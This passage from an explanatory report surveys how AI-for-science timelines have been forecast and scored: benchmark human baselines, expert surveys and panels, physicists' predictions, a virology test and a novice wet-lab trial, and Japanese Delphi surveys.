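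This forecast uses very little data on human performance. The top-performer level depends on two scores of 90%, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from the best player of GeoBench, a geography test. The medallist's score covers problems of every difficulty level, but the lab compared it with AI scores on only the hardest level. The ten-month interval can't plausibly account for the uncertainty about how top performers in every technical field would score.

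A human baseline can be unclear even when many people contribute to it. The lab's table lists two expert scores on GPQA Diamond, 81% and 70%, so whether an AI system that scores 75% has passed the experts depends on which score is used. The human score on FrontierMath is 35%, the share of problems that teams totalling 40 people, including specialists and exceptional undergraduates, solved between them in four and a half hours with internet access. The problems can take experts much longer than that, so the score partly reflects the time limit.

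Weak human baselines are common. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for more rigorous ones, checked 115 baselines against a list of good practices and found shortcomings in how researchers collect and report them.

When the lab included tests of common sense, its method wrongly ranked average people above experts in the experts' own fields. This happened because average people had mostly taken tests on which AI did badly, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The lab had removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks from the main analysis to avoid this error.

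In late August 2026, the same lab replaced the single scale with four in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*: scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long computer tasks, abstract puzzles, and older question-answering tests. The paper estimated an 85–95% probability for each human group, including the top performers, that AI had already passed it on the science scale. Most of the difference from the earlier date of October 2027 seems to come from the new method rather than from AI progress, because the new science scale puts every AI model since 2023 above the human groups.

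The lab doubts that this scale measures research ability and thinks it mainly rewards recall of facts from across a field. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of potentially dangerous knowledge, experts in the subject scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%. A chemist may know a few reactions extremely well and still do badly on such a test.

AI was weaker on the other two scales the lab used for forecasting. On long computer tasks, the best models were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the lab expected them to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, it expected AI to match individual experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the lab had to assume that experts do at least as well as generalists on every skill. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, with AI about to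 pass every group on computer tasks but still behind average people on puzzles.

None of these scales corresponds to a scientific sub-field. They can help a forecaster who knows which skills a sub-field needs, but someone still has to decide how much of, say, synthetic chemistry is recalling facts and how much is long tasks.

### Which tasks become tests

All these trends are measured on tasks that somebody has turned into a test. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, because test designers choose tasks that are easy to run and score. By Wei's law, AI also improves fastest on these tasks.

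METR's researcher explains that most designers, including his own team, also choose tasks by difficulty, building tests that AI fails now but might pass in a year or two. Tasks that AI won't be able to do for twenty years are unlikely to be included. Forecasters who use past benchmarks to estimate how fast AI solves scientific problems will therefore tend to be too optimistic about the rest of science.

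Screening out easy questions can distort the start of a trend. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test from early 2025, excluded any question that AI could already answer, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 only 8%. Some of the early improvement on such a test may occur because later models have different gaps in their knowledge from the models used for screening. A forecaster who fits a curve to those first scores could overestimate how fast AI is improving.

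METR has begun to measure work that is harder to score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

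These results fit Wei's law and supply some of the missing scores on tasks that are hard to check, but two tasks are too few to establish a growth rate. If judgement improves as quickly as coding but from a lower level, the conversion formula implies a delay of months or a few years. If it improves as slowly as Tesla's self-driving software did, the delay could be more than a decade. METR will need several more rounds of the same tasks to tell which is happening.

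## Expert judgement: surveys, panels and named predictions

Forecasters can extend a trend only where a test exists. Most scientific work has no such test, so they ask experts. Experts can consider things that no benchmark measures, such as how physicists choose their problems. But they don't always explain how they reached a date, and a small change in a question's wording can move their answers by decades.

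The longest-running survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

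### How answers become a timing window

Some respondents named the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged all the curves, year by year.

Suppose one respondent gives a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and another gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. The average of their probabilities for 2040 is 50%, so the combined 50% date is 2040. Averaging their two 50% dates would give 2045.

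Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. For example, the type of curve that Grace and colleagues used always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen.

The form of the question also affected the dates. In Grace and colleagues' regression, people asked to name years expected machines to do every task about 30% sooner than people asked to give probabilities. The researchers knew of no clear evidence that either form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

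Where respondents had been undergraduates mattered even more. The combined 50% date was 30 years away for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. The headline figure of 45 years therefore depends heavily on who replied, and a forecaster can't improve it by listening only to the most cited researchers.

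### The milestones closest to research

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and at least 24 people considered each one. Three of the milestones resemble research or the skills it needs.

| Milestone | Replies | 50% date | Nearest arrival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a simulated world by experimenting in it | 52 | 2031 | Task |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 45 | 2050 | Test |
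| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and choose which theorems to prove | 31 | 2059 | Whole research process |

The early date for the simulated world fits the theory that data and feedback matter, because an AI system could run as many experiments there as needed and get the results at once. The Putnam date doesn't fit, because contest problems have known solutions, yet respondents expected AI to match the best students at about the same time as it wrote a bestselling novel. They also expected AI to go from winning a student contest to doing a mathematician's whole job in less than ten years. The respondents were machine-learning researchers and may not have known much about the work mathematicians do between contests and published papers.

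The survey's 50% date for the Putnam milestone was almost certainly far too late. AI systems that solve most of First Proof's research problems have surely passed the standard of an undergraduate contest, 24 years before that date. The theorem milestone is harder to judge because the survey didn't define "routinely" or "autonomously", but a system that proves a publishable theorem once, on a problem chosen by a mathematician, wouldn't meet it.

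AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to VentureBeat, respondents in 2023 expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years. That put the date at 2045, 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. But they expected AI to discover the laws of a simulated world in 12 years, or 2035, four years later than in the 2016 survey, even though AI had not become worse at finding equations. They also gave AI a 50% chance of solving, within 27 years, a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000.

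A milestone's forecast date can move between survey rounds because people changed their minds or because different people answered. With only a few dozen replies per milestone, a change of four years could easily come from who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents, and compares 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Matching answers this way measures changes of mind better, but 49 people are too few to say much about any single milestone.

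### The milestones that have come due

Grace and colleagues expected their 32 milestones to provide evidence of how reliable the experts were, because the experts had given 20 of them at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. The table shows six of the 20.

| Milestone | 50% date | Position on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Probably met: the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, though not at the World Series |
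| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | Not met |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | Mid-2024 | Met some years earlier by language models |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not met |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | Early 2025 | Probably met: DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten a standard human score on 57 games in 2020 |
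| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | Met some years earlier by language models |

These verdicts are informal, because the milestone descriptions don't specify who decides whether they have been met. According to the survey, each of the 20 milestones had at least a 50% chance of happening by mid-2026, so if the experts were well calibrated, at least ten should have been met by then, though not necessarily all. At least ten probably have been, since many of the 20 involve language, speech or games.

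Respondents predicted the order of the milestones much less accurately than the number. They expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program wrote a good school essay, but the essay came first. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of occupations was wrong in the same direction.

### All tasks in 45 years, all jobs in 122

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 122 years, compared with 45 years for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

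The gap has persisted in every round. The table takes respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and 50% dates from several sources, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) for the 2023 round and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), for the latest round.

| Survey round | Respondents | All tasks | All jobs |
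|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest round don't know why the gap is so large, but think different definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of employers, customs and laws, even though the question is only about whether machines could do the work.

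Respondents were especially cautious about their own job. In 2016, those from Asia gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task within 30 years, but a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher only within 109 years. One person couldn't consistently believe both, though different people may have answered the two questions. Someone who asks chemists when AI will "do every task in chemistry" should expect a much earlier date than someone who asks when it will "do a chemist's job".

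The all-tasks date has moved earlier in every round, by 19 years in total over eight years. This suggests that the researchers react to progress too slowly, because a group that knows next year's news will probably make its date earlier should make it earlier now. But three moves are too few to prove a bias, and the largest, between 2022 and 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT.

The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio notes that the latest round probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts used to compile its list. Only 10% of the people it contacted replied. They answered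 in December 2024, 21 months before the results became public.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and later set up a panel, known as LEAP, to collect expert opinions more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. LEAP has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer questions, so the institute can compare the groups.

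Panelists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing. For numerical questions, they give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This produces a range for each person as well as a range across the panel. Surveying the same people repeatedly also makes it easier to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responded.

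The institute settles some questions with a published figure, such as the best AI score on the FrontierMath benchmark. The answer to another depends on whether panelists in 2030 choose the slow, moderate or rapid description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported the forecast for this question as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They later corrected the wording, because panelists had estimated the share of the panel that would choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", for example, the chance of "rapid" winning a majority would be zero.

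In mathematics, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% expected a score of 90% or more. The public's median forecast was lower, at 50%. AI saturated the benchmark within about ten months of these forecasts, so most of the panel badly underestimated the pace.

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Because substantial help is enough, this condition is much easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts question about solving such a problem, for which the 50% date was 2050. This forecast question corresponds to the result threshold, but someone will have to decide how much help counts as substantial.

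That decision may come early. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions a September announcement of an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the seven problems. If the institute settles its question as "yes", the median forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for one of 30%.

The experts disagreed even more about drugs. They forecast what share of sales revenue from recently approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. A quarter expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. The 2022 cut-off excludes older software, which solves part of the definition problem in Epoch AI's drug forecast. But if trials and approval take about eight years, as Epoch assumes, a drug approved in 2040 has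 to leave the laboratory by about 2032. The result therefore depends on how quickly companies adopt AI in the next few years, as well as how good it becomes.

Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own doubts. Finding the expert who is right would therefore remove only about half of the variation. Knowing the experts' professions is also little help in finding that person, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. The institute didn't choose any of these groups for their knowledge of drug discovery.

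In spring 2026 the panel answered questions about software tasks, which make up much of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected more progress than experts in this survey, although they had expected slightly less in the 2025 surveys.

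The experts' date of 2030 is hard to reconcile with another of their answers. When the survey began in April 2026, AI's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. If it didn't reach eight hours until 2030, it would be doubling only once every two and a half to three years after 2026.

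Some experts may have expected progress to stall, perhaps for lack of computing power, which would make their 50% date later. People may also be confident extending a trend for eight months but not for four years. A forecaster who uses such a panel should ask for both short-range and long-range dates, then check whether one plausible curve fits both.

### Horizon scanning

Some organisations collect expert opinion without asking for probabilities. In horizon scanning, they ask researchers what may be coming and arrange the answers by how far off they seem. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, publishes a "radar" of this kind that covers many areas of science. GESDA's *AI for science* describes three stages:

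- In 5 years, AI speeds up discovery in fields with a lot of data, such as astronomy and genomics.
- In 10 years, AI becomes routine in some areas, especially those that run many experiments at once or rely on complex simulations.
- In 25 years, AI systems generate and test theories on their own, and AI becomes the "curator" of numerous disciplines.

The order matches the theory that data-rich fields come first, but nobody can score the stages as written, because GESDA gives them no probabilities and no test for "accelerates" or "routine". A defender could say that the 5-year stage has already happened, since programs such as AlphaMissense help researchers interpret genomes, while a critic could say that it hasn't, since researchers still aren't making discoveries in genomics any faster.

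GESDA asks researchers to rate how uncertain the breakthroughs are, how much they would change research and society, and how much people can do about them now. None of these ratings is a forecast of when AI will match experts. The first two stages don't correspond to an arrival threshold, because they describe how much a field uses AI. Only the 25-year stage comes close to one, the threshold for the whole research process.

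To score the 10-year stage, someone would first have to choose a field, a measure and a cut-off. They could ask, for example, whether at least half of the genomics preprints posted in 2035 will acknowledge using AI to propose hypotheses.

### Theoretical physics: from two years to thirty

Theoretical physics is a good field for comparing named predictions because several people who know it well have made them. It is also a hard case for theories that predict AI progress from a field's features. The work is desk-based and much of it is mathematics, which favours AI, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expected slower gains there because the field lacks data.

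Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, gave the earliest date. He told *Quanta Magazine* in early 2026 that he saw a 50% chance of AI mostly replacing theoretical physicists within two or three years. He meant AI that writes papers as good as those of Edward Witten and Nima Arkani-Hamed, two of the most admired living theorists. This is a demanding version of the whole-process threshold, since most theorists can't write papers that good, and it applies to a field without bench work. Kaplan was also predicting an effect on employment.

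Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who worked with Claude on 36 manuscripts, gave a later date for a vaguer event. At a physics conference in March 2026, he predicted that language models will surpass human intelligence in five years (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). "Human intelligence" doesn't match any of the four thresholds. Schwartz measured intelligence by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and said that this number grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, it would grow 100,000-fold in five years. But his scale has no human baseline, so it can't show when a model would equal a physicist.

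The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, strongly disagreed. Speaking for himself, he argued that good physicists ask good questions and give answers that go against the consensus, while language models produce it. Yet Chua reports that both men independently thought AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. If AI can also do the calculations, it would be close to the whole-process threshold around 2036. They therefore disagree more about what AI lacks today than about when it might catch up, although "might" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

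Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, starts *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) from the hypothesis that people have "perhaps 30 years (and maybe significantly fewer)" to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over, and asks which discoveries would still matter afterwards. He thinks a new particle probably wouldn't, but physics that allowed much more powerful computers might, because it would change AI itself.

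The 30 years are a working assumption, not a forecast that AI will take over physics in the 2050s. Kent writes that his argument holds whether human-level AI within a few decades has a 1% or a 99% chance. He does give probabilities elsewhere in the essay, such as 25% that gravity is not quantum. He also has a bet with a colleague, Renato Renner, about whether physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. Renner has staked 100 cases of wine against Kent's one, so Kent would break even if his chance of winning were about 1%.

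| Who | When | What would happen | Nearest arrival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50% by 2028–29 | AI writes papers as good as the best theorists' and mostly replaces theorists | Whole research process, plus an effect on jobs |
| Schwartz | By 2031 | Language models surpass human intelligence | None of the four |
| Schwartz and Ginsberg | Possibly by 2036 | AI asks good questions | Part of the whole research process |
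| Kent | Perhaps by the mid-2050s, as an assumption | AI takes over the steering of fundamental physics | Whole research process |

4gravitons' blog post *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* replies to Kaplan by granting, for the sake of argument, that an AI system can reliably write papers that physicists find as insightful, clear and trustworthy as Witten's. It then considers who would lose a job. Universities hire people partly because they can win grants, and an AI system can't apply for one. Physicists might use AI for most of their work, but some areas would forbid it while others welcomed it. Wealthy outsiders might pay for AI physicists, which would work on topics their funders had heard of. So AI would spread unevenly across sub-fields, and people's decisions would set the pace.

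This is a strong objection to the word "replaced", but it doesn't show that Kaplan is wrong about the papers. 4gravitons expects people who already want to cut research budgets to use AI as an argument long before it can write papers like Witten's, so theorists could lose posts before AI is as good as they are.

Ability and employment need separate questions. The one about ability could read:

> Will a trial published by 31 December 2029 report that at least ten theoretical physicists, without knowing who wrote each paper, rated those written by AI without human help at least as highly as those by leading theorists in the same sub-field? If nobody publishes a trial making this comparison by then, the question is void.

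The other question could be whether universities advertise fewer than half as many posts in theoretical physics in 2029 as they did in 2025. Suppose a forecaster agrees with Kaplan that AI has a 50% chance of writing such papers by then. She thinks there is a 10% chance that posts fall by more than half if it does, and a 2% chance, from budget cuts, if it doesn't. Her probability for the second question is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6%. She can therefore accept Kaplan's view of the technology and still think that posts probably won't fall that far.

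Kaplan and Schwartz would look more accurate than Kent if AI wrote Witten-level papers in 2029, but only Kaplan has given a probability that could be scored. Kaplan's and Ginsberg's companies would both benefit from a belief in rapid progress, yet Ginsberg told young physicists that he remained hopeful they had a role to play, so employers' interests don't neatly explain the disagreement.

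## Forecasts that have been scored against outcomes

Some forecasts about AI in science can already be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, collected three sets of them: a broad tournament in 2022, a survey about a virology test, and predictions about a laboratory trial. Kaplan's forecast for theoretical physics can't be scored before 2028, and most forecasts of expert-level AI are for later dates.

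### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

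AI progress was one of the biggest surprises for the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Brier scores in the table treat each row as a yes-or-no question.

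| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would have scored 0.25, far better than either group. The Olympiad result exaggerates the error a little, because forecasters gave a year for that question, so it could be scored by 2025 only if AI succeeded early.

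Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters were closer on both questions because they expected less change, which was also why they did worse on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

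Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores don't fit either description, so the tournament is weak evidence that extending a trend predicts them better than human judgement does. Epoch AI extended such a trend for FrontierMath, and its forecast also underestimated the speed of progress.

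The institute compared participants' accuracy so far on short-range questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore gave little indication of whose long-range forecasts to trust.

More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which avoids arguments about the definition by leaving the decision to one person. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, they will score 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If he doesn't, both will score less than 0.01, so the experts' higher figure will barely affect their score.

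### A virology test that AI passed years early

The second set of forecasts comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve problems with virology experiments. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030.

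The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to obtain the human scores. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so lack of biological knowledge doesn't explain the error. They may have been wrong because they didn't know how good AI already was, or how badly people do on the test. Virologists with internet access average only about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Someone who assumed that specialists score 80% would expect AI to need more time to catch up. Measuring the human baseline before the survey would have removed that source of error.

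The published median isn't enough to calculate a Brier score. A respondent whose 50% date was 2032 might have given a 15% chance of a match by mid-2025, a merely unlucky forecast that would score 0.72, or a 1% chance, a badly overconfident one that would score 0.98.

The date mattered because respondents had also estimated how such an ability would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By their own estimates, the higher risk they expected in the 2030s was already present in 2025. They thought safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders could bring it back down close to 0.3%.

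AI had met the test threshold for a kind of work that sits well above bench work on the map of biology. The expected rise in risk also depended on the assumption that good written answers would help people do the work.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched the top team of virologists.

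Participants worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2% (4 of 77) with language models and 6.6% (5 of 76) without them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these two figures before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The last column gives the second figure divided by the first.

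| Who | Without language models | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Virologists made the largest errors about success rates, yet their medians imply the smallest benefit from AI. They seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged language models, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so the size of their error is uncertain. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples.

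Chance could account for some of the gap between forecasts and results, because so few people succeeded. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, a group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the forecasts for people without AI may have been about right. The forecasts for people with AI were clearly too high. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, this would have happened less than once in 200 trials.

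The trial provides much weaker evidence about the ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3, so the main result can't rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances. Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio is the closest to this estimate.

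The group with AI also made more partial progress. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. If AI had made no difference, an advantage in success rates at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The planners had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn its techniques from a mentor, but more than half of those without AI succeeded.

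Some mistakes were made before participants handled any materials. One core task began with exact technical choices, which the language models often got wrong. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. A better model could correct such mistakes even if the beginner's handling skills did not improve. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, which suggests that handling was easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

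Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture. This is evidence against the idea that participants used AI too little, although they may have used it badly. Their only training was a four-hour course that both groups took.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. The forecasters may have overcorrected, since AI was improving quickly and chance alone could easily move the result by several successes.

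### Too slow on tests, too fast at the bench

AI improved on written tests faster than forecasters expected, but it helped people with lab work less than they expected. The AI Impacts milestones for school essays and laundry suggest a similar pattern. A forecaster might therefore want to move all her dates for tests earlier and all her dates for lab work later.

The evidence for the first correction is weaker than four independent misses would be, because one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, probably lies behind all four AI results in the tournament. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But that chance could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, if the events always happened together or not at all. That is still a bad miss, but it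 could happen to a good forecaster once in a career. The virology result has the same cause, so it adds less evidence than an independent result would.

The only trial of bench work measured how much AI helped beginners, which corresponds to none of the four arrival thresholds. Forecasters were wrong about the size of that effect in one particular summer, which depended on the participants and the eight-week limit as well as on AI, whereas their errors on the tests were about when AI would reach a given level. A better test would be to ask forecasters when a beginner who follows an AI system's instructions will succeed as often as an experienced technician, since that question would at least have a date and a human baseline.

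The results also don't show which group of forecasters to trust. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have mattered more than knowledge of virology in predicting the trial, but they caution that one noisy result can't settle this. In the tournament, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. They expected less change than the experts both times, which hurt their accuracy on the tests but helped it on the trial, so their success on the trial could reflect a general tendency to expect little change rather than skill.

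### Fifty years of Japanese forecasts

A longer record with more questions might show whether the errors really differ by field. Japan, which has the longest record, has run a national survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts when advances in science and technology will happen over the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which respondents answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The median year becomes the forecast.

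*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how panels of experts reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true at least in part. That share was high in health, life science, environment and safety, and low in transport and energy. Information technology had a high share of topics that had come true completely. Topics that experts had expected sooner were more likely to have come true.

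These figures can't show whether the experts' dates were too early or too late, because the panels didn't compare the forecast years with the actual ones. The panels thought the actual year was often too hard to pin down. An advance that was forecast for 1985 and arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The 70% shows that Japanese experts were fairly good at naming things that would eventually happen, which is useful for planning research but is weak evidence of how well they could predict dates.

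The verdict also depends on partial successes. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), compares the surveys about twenty years after each one.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
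| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If only full successes count, the forecasts seem to have become steadily worse. If partial successes also count, the success rate was slightly higher in the fifth survey (68%) than in the first (64%). Later surveys included more basic science, so neither comparison shows whether the experts' skill had changed.

未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) describes a later check of the fifth to seventh surveys that tried to rely less on opinion. For topics that seemed to have come true, researchers looked for public evidence and asked experts only about those they couldn't judge objectively. Anyone scoring GESDA's stages or the AI Impacts milestones could use the same procedure.

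Yokoo also gives dated cases, and two from biology show why no single correction fits all forecasts about bench work. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. Researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so the forecast was about 18 years too late. Experts have been too optimistic about drugs to stop cancer from spreading. In the fifth survey, they expected a treatment to be in practical use by 2007, and the expected date has moved later in every round since. In the ninth survey, they expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

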